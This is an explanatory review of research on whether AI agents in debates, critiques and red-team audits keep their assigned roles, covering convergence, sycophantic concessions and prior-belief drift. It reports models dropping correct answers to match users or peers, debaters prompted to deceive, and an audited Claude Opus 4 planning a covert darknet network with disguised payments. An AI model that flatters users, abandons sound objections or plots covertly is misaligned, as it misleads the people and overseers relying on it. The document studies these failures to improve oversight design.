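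Convergence should also be compared with what happens when agents revise alone. Before any revision, an average of 58.4 percent of the agents in a Qwen team shared the most common answer to a mathematics question. This share rose to 83.5 percent after debate, but it also rose to 73.0 percent among agents that had revised alone. An increase more than half as large therefore occurred without communication, presumably because copies of one model tend to settle on the same answer when they check their work. On the science questions, agreement fell from 87.2 to 81.7 percent after solo revision but rose to 90.1 percent after debate, so the peers probably caused the convergence there.

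Agents can also abandon answers without converging, as those running on Ministral-3-8B did. In the last round on the mathematics questions, they gave up 70 percent of their correct answers after reading their peers' text, and the team's final accuracy was 20.7 percent, compared with 48.3 percent after solo revision. But they agreed with one another less after debate than after revising alone, and only 26.5 percent gave the answer most common among their peers. The peers' text seems to have confused the agents more than it persuaded them.

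Bertalanič and Fortuna call that last measure "modal sycophancy", and it reaches 85.5 percent for Qwen on the science questions. The name is misleading, because the measure also counts agents that held the majority's answer from the start. A reasoning model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, changed only 2.2 percent of its answers in the last round on the science questions, yet its modal sycophancy was 97.4 percent. Debate also raised that model's accuracy from 86 to 90 percent, compared with 87 percent after solo revision.

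### Corrections as well as errors

A change that a peer caused can still be an improvement. Of the 960 changes that met Hao and colleagues' strict test, 349 went from a wrong answer to the correct one, 295 from the correct answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. These totals understate how readily agents accept corrections, because about half of the stable agents with wrong answers had no peer with the right answer to copy.

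Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that began with the correct answer with agents that began with a wrong answer but had at least one correct peer. The initially correct agents tended to have more peers who agreed with them, so the researchers weighted both groups to the same distribution of support. After seeing peers' answers, 33.1 percent of the initially wrong agents adopted the correct answer, while 24.4 percent of the initially correct agents adopted a wrong one. With peers' reasoning, the figures were 40.4 and 32.1 percent. In both conditions, the rate of helpful changes was more than eight percentage points higher than the rate of harmful ones.

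The general finding in favor of helpful adoption does not extend to agents that stand alone, as debaters usually do in oversight debate. When all four peers disagreed with them, correct agents adopted a wrong answer 68.4 percent of the time after seeing the peers' answers, and 95.9 percent after also reading their reasoning. Wrong agents in the same situation adopted the correct answer 60.1 and 75.8 percent of the time. Part of this reversal comes from the definitions, since a correct agent can switch to any of the wrong options, while a wrong agent must switch to the single correct one to count as corrected. The group also included only 98 correct agents.

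Other experiments disagree about whether revision does more harm or good. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed each model six simulated peer responses and found harmful revisions easier to produce than corrections. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found large benefits from debate on logic puzzles in which some characters lie. Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles that teams solved from 17 to 69 percent. Agents in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97 percent of the time, while those in a wrong majority corrected themselves in only 3.6 to 34.4 percent of cases, depending on the model. But this study had no solo condition either, and that omission can exaggerate the benefits of debate as well as the harm. The debates took agents through each puzzle one character at a time, which might also have helped an agent working alone.

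Reading peers' reasoning can change a group's final answers without changing its overall accuracy. Over all 4,900 questions in the GPT-4o experiment, the majority vote was correct 77.35 percent of the time, whether agents had read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with solo revision, reading peers' reasoning made the group's answer right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107.

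Suppressing only the harmful changes is also hard. Hao and colleagues told agents that seemed likely to switch answers not to do so merely because others had chosen a different option. Both harmful and helpful changes tended to become less common, and accuracy did not measurably improve. Losing helpful changes is a real drawback in a peer debate, but for an oversight debater even a helpful change is a concession.

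### What a sound test of an assigned role needs

The first requirement is a control without an opponent. The same debater should receive the same instruction to defend answer B and write the same number of speeches, but receive a neutral request to continue in place of each opposing message. The length should match because neutral clarifications alone lowered accuracy by an average of 4.43 points across eight models in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), although they changed neither the task nor the correct answer. A second control could insert arguments of similar length from an unrelated debate, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did with reasoning. Each condition would need several runs, because three identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22.4 percent of comparisons on GPQA-Diamond.

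Suppose 75 percent of debaters still defend B after twenty turns alone, and 60 percent do so after twenty turns against an opponent. Only the 15-point difference is evidence that the opponent made them stop defending B. The 25 percent who stopped when alone would also have lost their role, but for a different reason and probably with a different remedy.

The control must also keep the debater's own earlier speeches. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a control that deletes only the line of pressure and keeps the model's earlier answer. In that control, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer up to 26 percent of the time. A control in which the model answers the question afresh would remove the influence of its earlier answer along with the pressure.

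Position and function need separate scores. A grader can score position by comparing each speech with the assigned answer. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses a suitable rule, which counts a major reversal as a flip but not a minor concession or an added nuance. Under this rule, a debater that only repeats its answer would get a perfect position score. A function score would measure whether the speech answers the opponent's latest argument and gives the judge a reason to doubt it. Neither Qian's layers nor the echoing grader measured this.

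*Who Flips?* (2026) reports that phrases such as "you are right" were about six times as common in replies that changed an answer as in replies that kept it. Such phrases are a useful warning sign, but they can't replace either score, because a debater may also use them when it concedes only a minor point.

The last requirement is a record of when the answer changed. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes 300 five-turn conversations in which a simulated user pressed an opinion and a judge model classified the reply at every turn. The verdict stayed the same across all five turns in only 31.5 percent of the conversations. In 44 percent, the model's first reply did not agree with the user but its last reply did. When the user pressed indirectly, models tended to concede from the first turn. A grader who read only the last reply could not tell a model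 that gave in at once from one that held out for four turns.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) offers a measure that fits this purpose. Let *C*ₜ be the share of agents that have kept their original answer at every turn up to *t*. An agent that switches once counts as lost from then on, even if it later switches back. The turn-by-turn risk discussed earlier is then

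*h*ₜ = 1 − *C*ₜ / *C*ₜ₋₁.

If *C* falls from 90 to 81 percent at turn 10, the risk at that turn is 10 percent. If it falls from 20 to 18 percent at turn 30, the risk is still 10 percent, although far fewer agents change. Comparing *h*ₜ with and without an opponent would show whether the risk rises as the debate gets longer and how much the opponent adds to it. A debater can also concede in one speech and return to its assigned side in the next, so the researchers should record these returns separately.

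*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes a way to find when within a turn an agent's answer changes. The agent has to answer after reading its peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. If its answer has already changed, reading the messages was enough to change it, and if it changes only later, the agent's own reasoning played a part. In an oversight debate, researchers would have to keep this extra answer out of the transcript so that it did not commit the debater to a position.

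The 20-turn debates in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* come closest to meeting these requirements. They included a baseline without assigned sides, but the models in it still had a partner, and the stance ratings did not measure how well the models argued. No debater wrote twenty speeches for its side without getting any replies, so that comparison is missing.

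## Whether debaters yield to the opponent or to what the model already believes

A debater may give up its assigned answer because of its opponent's influence or because the model already believed a different answer. Most debate experiments can't separate these causes, because a debater assigned the wrong answer normally faces an opponent assigned the right one, which is usually also what the model already believes. The opponent's influence would weaken both sides and take time to work, whereas prior belief would weaken only the debater arguing against it, and could do so as early as the opening speech.

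### Debaters with the wrong answer

While preparing their three-round debates about science-fiction stories, Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt forbade it, and did so much more than debaters with the right answer. They called this a "self-defeating bias" and attributed it to training on human feedback, which rewards honesty.

The imbalance doesn't settle the cause, because debaters with the wrong answer also face an opponent with better quotations. A comparison condition called consultancy is more informative because it has no opponent to yield to. A single model defends one answer while a judge asks questions. Consultants with the wrong answer conceded too, and a small change to the wording of their prompt could add concessions on another 3 percent of the questions. When the researchers gave debaters with the wrong answer a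 separate prompt with tips on how to deceive, some admitted that they were defending the incorrect answer.

Debaters sometimes kept defending an answer even when they believed the other one, however. For each four-option question, the researchers paired the right answer with the "best distractor", the wrong option that annotators considered most tempting. A long story usually contains a few lines that seem to support such an option. Concessions became less common with this pairing, although the debaters could still read the story and presumably still knew the right answer, which a judge model with access to the story chose 92.5 percent of the time. On two other sets of questions, MMLU and AQuA, a persuasive case for a wrong answer was much harder to write, and the debaters often conceded or pointed out the errors they had slipped into their own solutions. Changing the prompts did not solve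 the problem.

These models therefore tended to concede when they had reason to reject their answer and little to say for it. The planted agents described earlier fit this pattern, as they often swapped an assigned wrong answer for another they chose themselves.

Another agent's text could also lead a debater to concede, even when that agent was trying to help. In some runs, a critic model suggested improvements to each draft. Debaters then conceded more often, because the critic could ask a debater with the wrong answer for evidence that didn't exist. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by restating the assigned answer in the request for a revision, letting the debater ignore suggestions that would hurt its case, and telling the critic to help the debater defend its side. They also began each debate with a message, written in the debater's name, that accepted the assigned answer,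 and this opening helped Claude 2.1 in particular. Training might also reduce concessions, since the self-play method of Arnesen and colleagues rewards a debater for defending whichever answer it is given.

Designers still guard against concessions, including hidden ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 spoke three times each. The researchers worried that debaters trained to be truthful might exploit ambiguous wording to drift toward a shared position. In one pair of statements about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. A debater with the false statement could describe research into aircraft that were already flying, and so agree with its opponent in different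 words. The rules prevented this by requiring the debater to stay consistent with a broader false claim, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This rule was a precaution, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.5 would have converged without it.

### Arguing against a belief

Khan and colleagues assumed that a model would prefer the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured models' beliefs directly, before any debate. The researchers collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas but also contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and a model's most common answer counted as its belief. The models then answered paraphrased versions, and the researchers dropped any question on which at least one model was inconsistent,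 which left 145.

In the debates, each model had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. In one format, the debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and every model argued both positions on every question. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

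so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own beliefs. They had the same kind of advantage in consultancy, where they faced no opponent.

A second comparison seemed to show the opposite. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that the same model had written about the same question, one supporting that model's belief and one opposing it. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

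The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and that people who lie often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which can look like better arguments. They are unsure whether this applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that a debater with an unpopular position has to present more evidence and attack harder, which would raise its marks for quality without necessarily persuading the judge.

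Haiku's own views probably decided many of the debates. In the simultaneous format, it chose the same position in 84.5 percent of its judgments on a question, although the debaters changed. Suppose that Haiku shared a debater's prior belief on 80 percent of the questions. A debater arguing for its belief would then win

0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155 = 0.707,

or about 71 percent of the time, even if it argued no better than its opponent. To rule this out, researchers could take questions on which two models hold opposite beliefs and have both models defend the same position before the same judge.

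The prompt forbade concessions, so neither comparison counts them. But the models could defend positions they did not hold without special training in dishonesty, and they were more combative when they did. On questions with no provable answer, debaters do not seem to soften within three turns when they argue against their own beliefs.

The same experiment found that a judge's views can also influence which side a model takes. Before some debates, models read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with their belief, such as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice, and then chose a side. They frequently chose the judge's side, whereas they rarely departed from their beliefs when they had no description. A debater that learns what its judge thinks might therefore abandon a position because of the judge, rather than because of its opponent or its own belief.

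### How to tell the two pulls apart

Convergence alone does not show which agent moved, or why. *DEBATE* (2025) compares role-playing agents with 2,788 people who discussed their opinions in groups of four, and finds that the agents agree too quickly. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports debates between agents built on a small Llama model that were not told to seek agreement. The similarity of their final positions averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. But copies of one model share a prior belief, so they would end up in the same place even if each ignored the others and went back to that belief. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) attributes such results to a trained pull toward conformity and helpfulness that is "fatal to sustained partisanship", but this explanation doesn't predict which partisan should give way.

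The direction of movement is more informative. Let *x* and *y* be the positions of two debaters on a scale from 0 to 10, and let *b* be the model's prior belief on the same scale. Suppose that in each round a debater closes a fraction α of the distance to its partner and a fraction β of the distance to *b*. The changes are

Δ*x* = α(*y* − *x*) + β(*b* − *x*)

Δ*y* = α(*x* − *y*) + β(*b* − *y*).

Adding them gives

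Δ*x* + Δ*y* = β(2*b* − *x* − *y*).

The pull toward the partner moves both debaters by the same amount in opposite directions, so it doesn't change the midpoint between them. The midpoint moves only if the prior belief also pulls on them. The table shows one round in which the debaters start at 2 and 9, the prior belief is 9, and each pull closes a fifth of the distance.

| Pull at work | First debater | Second debater | Midpoint |
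|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting positions) | 2.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Toward the partner | 3.4 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Toward the prior belief | 3.4 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Both | 4.8 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

The first debater moves equally far whether it yields only to its opponent or only to the model's prior belief, so a study that reports only the debater that gave way cannot distinguish the two causes. Yielding to the opponent (entrainment) is a likely cause if both debaters move, and the prior belief is a likely cause if only one does.

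There are two exceptions. If the model's prior belief lies midway between the debaters' positions, both debaters move toward the middle, as they would under entrainment. And if one debater is easier to persuade than the other, entrainment alone can look one-sided. Pairing two debaters from the same side avoids both problems. They start from the same position, so neither pulls the other, and any shared movement must have another cause.

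### Republicans who drift and Democrats who don't

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, ran this kind of comparison with simulated American voters. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, giving the two groups opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent's only instruction was "You are an American", and they used its answers as a measure of the model's own leaning. The agents spoke in turn, and after each round they rated how serious the issue was from 0 to 10. The software kept these ratings out of the conversation. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5, with 40 debates on each topic.

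On three of the four topics, the unaffiliated agent leaned toward the Democrat's view and stayed there, while the Republican moved a long way toward the unaffiliated agent's position. On illegal immigration, where the unaffiliated agent favored neither party, both partisans moved toward the middle. The partisans' average ratings never crossed the unaffiliated agent's. Most of the movement came in the first cycle, and there was little after nine messages (three per agent). This pattern is consistent with agents settling toward a fixed point and fits poorly with a feedback loop between them.

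The same drift occurred without the unaffiliated agent, so the partisans were not simply copying it. The most telling debates were between two Republicans, who both became more moderate even though neither argued for the Democrats' view. Pairs of Democrats also moved toward the model's leaning. Entrainment cannot explain why two agents who start in agreement move away from their shared position.

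Taubenfeld and colleagues also changed the model's leaning. They had a partisan agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers, and repeated the debates with the original life stories. After training on Republican answers, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. This confirms that the model's leaning influences the agents it plays. But the training shifted the ratings as a whole, so the result is weaker evidence about what causes drift within a conversation.

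These agents played characters, could not win or lose, and rated themselves. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used a format closer to a contest. A Republican agent and a Democrat agent tried to influence a Neutral agent over ten rounds, with opening and closing statements, and a separate model scored every statement from 1 to 7. The researchers ran ten debates per topic in each setup, with five models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini.

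The Republican generally shifted toward the Democrat, while the Democrat and the Neutral stayed near their starting points. This varied by topic, however. In the basic Llama 3.2 debates about guns, the Republican first moved toward stricter controls, then turned back and opposed them more strongly. DeepSeek R1 played the personas so poorly that its agents' scores were close together throughout, so the agents had barely taken on roles they could later abandon.

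The closing statements suggest that a Republican could move without hearing a new argument. Bandaru and colleagues compared debates with an announced closing statement and debates that ended with another ordinary round. For each agent they calculated

*R* = (*M* − *L*) / (*M* − *F*),

where *F* is the score of its first statement, *L* the score of its last and *M* its average in between. A positive *R* means that the agent returned toward its opening position, and a negative one means that it moved further away. The Republicans' average was −2.18 with a closing statement and −0.03 without. A Republican that opened at 2 and averaged 3 in the middle rounds would have to close at about 5.2 to get an *R* of −2.18. The Democrats' averages were 0.09 and 0.07.

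An announcement contains no argument from the opponent, so entrainment does not readily explain the difference. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because *R* becomes very large when an agent's opening and middle scores are nearly equal. The closing prompt also asked agents to reflect any shifts in opinion, which may have encouraged them to report a shift.

In the three-agent debates, the Neutral usually sided with the Democrat, so the Republican was outnumbered and faced twice as much opposing text. If agents drift toward their partners, the Republican could have moved most even if the model had no political leaning. The same-party pairs in the 2024 study avoid this problem. When Bandaru and colleagues paired two Republicans, one typically disregarded its persona and argued a contrary, more centrist position, again with no opponent to draw it there.

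Agents with an assigned side therefore move mostly in one direction, toward what the model already believes. Prasad and Nguyen's finding that debaters grew more confident is some further evidence against mutual yielding in debates that only one side can win. The 20-turn debates discussed earlier are harder to interpret. Several models moved toward neutral whichever side they had, which could mean yielding to the opponent or returning to a prior belief, because a chat model's prior belief on a contested issue may well be neutral.

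### Where the partner does matter

On three topics in the debates of Bandaru and colleagues, the first speaker temporarily influenced the other agents. Going by average scores, all the agents started further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did, but these differences had largely disappeared by the closing statements.

A partner influences the model much more when the partner is a user and the model has no assigned side. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* infers a model's opinions from how it concedes or resists. The model discusses each claim in three of the five-turn conversations described earlier, with a simulated user who argues for the claim, argues against it or remains undecided. A judge model then classifies the last reply. A model that ends up supporting the claim whichever side the user took has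 a position of its own, while one that ends up agreeing with both the user who argued for the claim and the user who argued against it is mirroring its partner.

The researchers tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. When the user asked for the model's opinion, the median model mirrored the user on 50 percent of topics. When the user argued without asking, the median rose to 79 percent, and ten of the 13 models mirrored the user on most topics. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 37 percent, Kimi K2 on 24 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8 percent. On about a fifth of the topics, Haiku either stayed balanced or opposed whichever side the user took.

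Models that had leaned against the user's side adopted it less often than models that had been neutral. With Opus 4.6 as the user, they did so in 71.0 and 83.6 percent of conversations, respectively. With the weaker Haiku 4.5 as the user, the figures were 59.3 and 80.9 percent. The three resistant models gave up an existing opinion only 6 to 27 percent of the time, whichever model argued with them.

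These results seem to contradict the political debates, but these assistants had been trained to accommodate their users and had no instruction to hold a side. The judge model also counted conceding the user's arguments as agreement, so some models might have chosen their original answer over the user's if asked to pick one. Repeating a conversation produced the same verdict only 79.1 percent of the time, so individual verdicts are noisy. Still, the results are another reason to quote an opponent's speeches in a transcript instead of presenting them as a user's messages.

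In *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), a model rates its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, two other copies of it argue for and against the statement, and the model rates it again. Because the model is given both sides instead of facing a single persistent partner, mirroring a partner would not move its rating consistently in one direction. Researchers could give an oversight debater the same rating task before and after a debate to see whether its own answer also changes when it concedes.

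In the October 2026 experiments with Opus 4.5 debaters, the judges showed both kinds of movement. The researchers used panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies as judges and instructed each copy to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate moved the judges toward the belief they had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.2 to 97.1 percent among those with the true belief and fell from 10.9 to 3.9 percent among those with the false one. A three-round discussion then brought the two groups' accuracy closer together, to 84.7 and 15.3 percent. Judges in the minority changed their answers in 25.1 percent of cases and judges in the majority in 8.2 percent, as expected from entrainment.

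Sonnet 4's own knowledge influenced these discussions less than one might expect. Without an instructed belief, it chose the true statement about 85 percent of the time before reading the debate. Yet in panels of seven copies, minority judges with the false belief switched less often than those with the true belief (8.6 versus 16.5 percent of cases). In panels of seven that mixed different models, minority judges with the false belief switched more often (27.8 versus 11.1 percent). Mixed panels may therefore be better than copies of one model at correcting a mistaken judge, and less likely to lead a correct one into error.

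## Whether critics and red-team agents hold out

Critics and red-team agents are given a task rather than an answer to defend. If debaters abandon their positions mainly because those positions conflict with what the model already believes, critics and red-team agents should stay in role longer. A critic can choose objections it has reason to accept, and a red-team agent need not argue for any answer. However, a critic may withdraw an objection because a reply has satisfied it, so giving in can look like doing the task well. Critics and red-team agents can also finish their task before the conversation ends, whereas a debater still has its assigned answer to defend in the last round.

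### Critics that receive a reply

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model judges an argument differently when it is presented as a reply to the model's own answer. They had eight models answer 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice collections, reasoning step by step. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently and used the other model's full reasoning as a challenge. The challenged model's first answer was correct in about half of these cases.

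In one condition, the user replied to the model's answer with the challenge and asked the model to assess the reasoning, consider its own earlier analysis and choose a final answer. In the other, the same model saw the question and both answers in a single request and picked the one it judged more accurate. The table shows how often each model chose the challenger's answer.

| Model | All cases: as a reply | All cases: side by side | Model was right: as a reply | Model was right: side by side |
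|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
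| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini accepted the challenge more often when it came as a reply. The three Llama models account for nearly four fifths of the average gap, and the overall differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini could be due to chance. The last two columns matter most for oversight, because a model that abandons a correct answer is like a critic that withdraws a sound objection. On average, the models abandoned correct answers 45 percent of the time in conversation and 31 percent when comparing the two answers side by side.

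This result fits poorly with the view that stating an answer commits a model to it. Both conditions included the model's original answer, but the model had given that answer in its own turn only in the conversation, where it usually abandoned the answer more easily. In this setting, the user's latest message seems to have influenced the model more than any tendency to stay consistent.

The wording of the challenge also affected how often models accepted the other answer. When the formal message contained only that answer, models accepted it 24.1 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent when it included part of the reasoning. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they accepted it 84.5 percent of the time and gave up correct answers in 75.7 percent of cases. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive tone. However, the formal messages also included a reminder to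 consider the prior analysis, while the casual one did not and could be read as an instruction. If the reminder explains the difference, designers could protect a critic with little effort by adding one to each reply it receives.

Models did respond to the quality of the arguments. In a sample of 319 full challenges, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher when the model gave way, and the model's own reasoning scored 2.58 points higher when it held out. A critic is therefore sometimes right to yield, because the other side has the better argument.

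A concession can also be hard to spot. Kim and Khashabi noticed that the models seldom apologized when they changed their answers, and instead distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's. Searching a critic's messages for phrases such as "you are right" would miss these cases.

None of the models had instructions to look for faults, and each faced only one challenge, from a user, so the experiment can't show whether a dedicated critic would weaken over ten replies from a program's author. It does suggest that, as a precaution, a designer could give each objection and the author's answer to a copy of the critic that has taken no part in the exchange. In the experiment, the side-by-side comparison also corrected more errors on balance. The share of wrong answers that models changed to the challenger's exceeded the share of right answers they changed by 24.6 percentage points,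 compared with 21.1 points for the reply.

### Reviewers with opposite starting verdicts

A reviewer can change its verdict and still do its job. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) applied this principle in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* to check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source document supports it. Language models often miss errors in fluent summaries, but they can find more valid objections when a prompt tells them that the summary is unfaithful.

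The procedure used four copies of Llama 3 70B. Two started with the verdict that the summary was faithful and two that it was unfaithful, regardless of what they would have said unprompted. They then argued for up to three rounds, aiming to agree. If they still disagreed, other copies of the model decided.

The evaluators saw their assigned verdicts only at the start. In later rounds, their prompts included the arguments so far but not the assignments. Assigning verdicts still improved the final decisions. On meeting summaries, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones) was 75.1 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for the same debate without assigned verdicts. On one set of news summaries, it rose from 60.3 to 66.9 percent. The evaluators caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

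These accuracy figures don't show how often evaluators switched sides, but another test gives indirect evidence. Koupaee and colleagues classified a summary as ambiguous if no evaluator had changed its verdict after three rounds. Compared with the judgments of professional linguists, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 66.1 percent, where guessing would score 50. The evaluators therefore tended to keep their opposing verdicts when both were defensible. This resembles the pattern in oversight debates, where models conceded more readily when they had few arguments for their side.

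A critic might therefore need its hostile instruction only for its first message. Once it has pointed out a possible fault, another agent can decide whether the fault is real, so it matters less if the critic later becomes more agreeable.

### Checkers that side with the user

Checkers can also fail from the start because of the person they are checking for. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (*Too Polite to Disagree*, 2026) ran panels of six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user claimed that a wrong answer to a factual question was right, and each model had to judge the claim. The models then saw one another's verdicts and could revise their own over about five rounds. Unlike the "peacemakers" in the peer debates described earlier, they had no instruction to please anyone.

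The researchers also asked each model the same questions neutrally, with no user's opinion in the prompt. One of their measures is

(cases in which the model endorses the user's answer) / (cases in which its neutral answer differed from the user's).

A high value means that a model often endorses answers it would not give when asked neutrally. Size alone did not predict this kind of agreement. In tests without peers, Qwen 2.5 14B endorsed the user's wrong answer on half the questions in abstract algebra and machine learning, while Qwen 2.5 32B almost never agreed with the user in any subject.

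The panels' accuracy fell as the discussion went on. Kasprova and colleagues then told each model how sycophantic its peers had been on earlier questions, using labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". With the labels, accuracy rose over the rounds, and the final majority verdict was right 10.5 percentage points more often. Most of the models also became less likely to switch to the user's answer.

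The decline without labels looks like an assigned role weakening as the exchange gets longer, but the setup may have contributed to it. Each model saw its peers' latest verdicts without the reasons for them, and never saw its own. Unlike a critic in a normal exchange, it therefore had no earlier statement to stay consistent with and no argument to assess.

### Audits that ended in spiritual talk

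The two agents in a red-team exchange have different jobs, but they can still end up agreeing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's tests, published with its release) describes a "spiritual bliss" state that appeared when two copies of the model talked to each other with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies soon began discussing consciousness, then thanking each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji (2,725 spirals in one transcript) or empty messages.

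The state also appeared in automated evaluations of alignment and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), where models had specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. About 13 percent of these interactions reached it within 50 turns.

In the published example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behavior. Claude Opus 4 first planned a covert network with darknet nodes and a way to disguise cryptocurrency payments. Midway through, it wrote that by understanding the system "we've fulfilled its purpose". It ended with short lines about a "gateless gate", followed by a title of the Buddha.

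Anthropic published only the target's lines from this exchange, so the example doesn't show how the auditor behaved. The target didn't have to keep plotting, and dropping a harmful plan may even be a good sign, but the auditor was supposed to keep testing. It may have joined in the spiritual talk, or it may have tried and failed to bring the target back to the scenario. The 13 percent is therefore the share of conversations that left the scenario, and the share of auditors that stopped testing could be lower.

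The target's own preferences are another possible cause. In a separate test in the same system card, Claude Opus 4 preferred doing nothing to 87.2 percent of harmful tasks. A model with a harmful role might therefore drift into spiritual talk to avoid the task. If so, this should happen more often with harmful roles than with harmless ones, but Anthropic gives only a combined figure for both.

### From 50 turns to 200

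The 13 percent figure invites a calculation about longer audits. If every turn carries the same risk *h*, then

(1 − *h*)⁵⁰ = 0.87,

which makes *h* about 0.28 percent. Over 200 turns, the chance of reaching the state would be

1 − (1 − *h*)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43.

In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish give reasons to doubt that the risk is constant. Both work at Anthropic, Bowman on safety and Fish on the possible welfare of models. According to Bowman, models discussing a topic reach a natural stopping point, begin to thank each other for the conversation, and then converge on the blissful state. Prompts that steer the conversation elsewhere prevent this. Applied to audits, this account suggests that auditor and target talk freely once the scenario is finished. The risk would be close to zero while the auditor still has something to test, and would rise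 only afterwards.

If the auditor runs out of things to test at turn 30 but the conversation continues, the whole 13 percent must come from the last 20 turns. That implies a risk of about 0.69 percent per idle turn. The table extends this calculation to a 200-turn audit.

| Assumption | Risk while testing | Risk once idle | Chance by turn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk at every turn | 0.28% | 0.28% | 43% |
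| Testing ends at turn 30, conversation continues | 0% | 0.69% | 69% |
| Testing lasts all 200 turns | 0% | 0.69% | 0% |

The 50-turn result is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 69 percent, depending on how much work the auditor has. Bowman's account implies that designers should give the auditor enough to do and let it stop when it has finished, rather than keep audits short as a constant rate would suggest.

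The open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 support Bowman's account. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual phase. Copies that had to continue mostly reached themes of cosmic unity by turn 30. If the risk was constant, it was at least 2.3 percent per turn, about eight times the rate in the evaluations. The comparison is rough, because the evaluations may have used a stricter definition of the state and often had a different kind of partner. Still, it suggests that having a task considerably lowers the risk.

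Petri, which came later, lets the auditor end the conversation. Anthropic lists this among the auditor's actions, and *A multi agent extension for Petri* explains that taking it closes the audit. The auditor can still stop too early, but it has less reason to fill empty turns.

Bowman also thinks that a feedback loop like the one proposed for echoing takes over after the stopping point, and that the models' trained warmth builds on itself until they produce mantras and spirals. But the interviewer Clara Collier pointed out that such a loop should make the conversations increasingly manic, whereas they eventually calm down. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases, from ordinary discussion to speculation, then mania, then near silence. A simple loop doesn't explain the calm. A sequence of phases is also hard to describe with a constant risk, because a conversation must pass through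 the earlier phases before it can reach the later ones.

### What changed in later models

By 2026, models in Anthropic's tests of open-ended conversation no longer entered the spiritual state, but they still had difficulty stopping. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported on 200 conversations for each of several models, in which two copies of the model talked for 30 turns. The spiritual state appeared in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onward. However, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57 percent of Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji.

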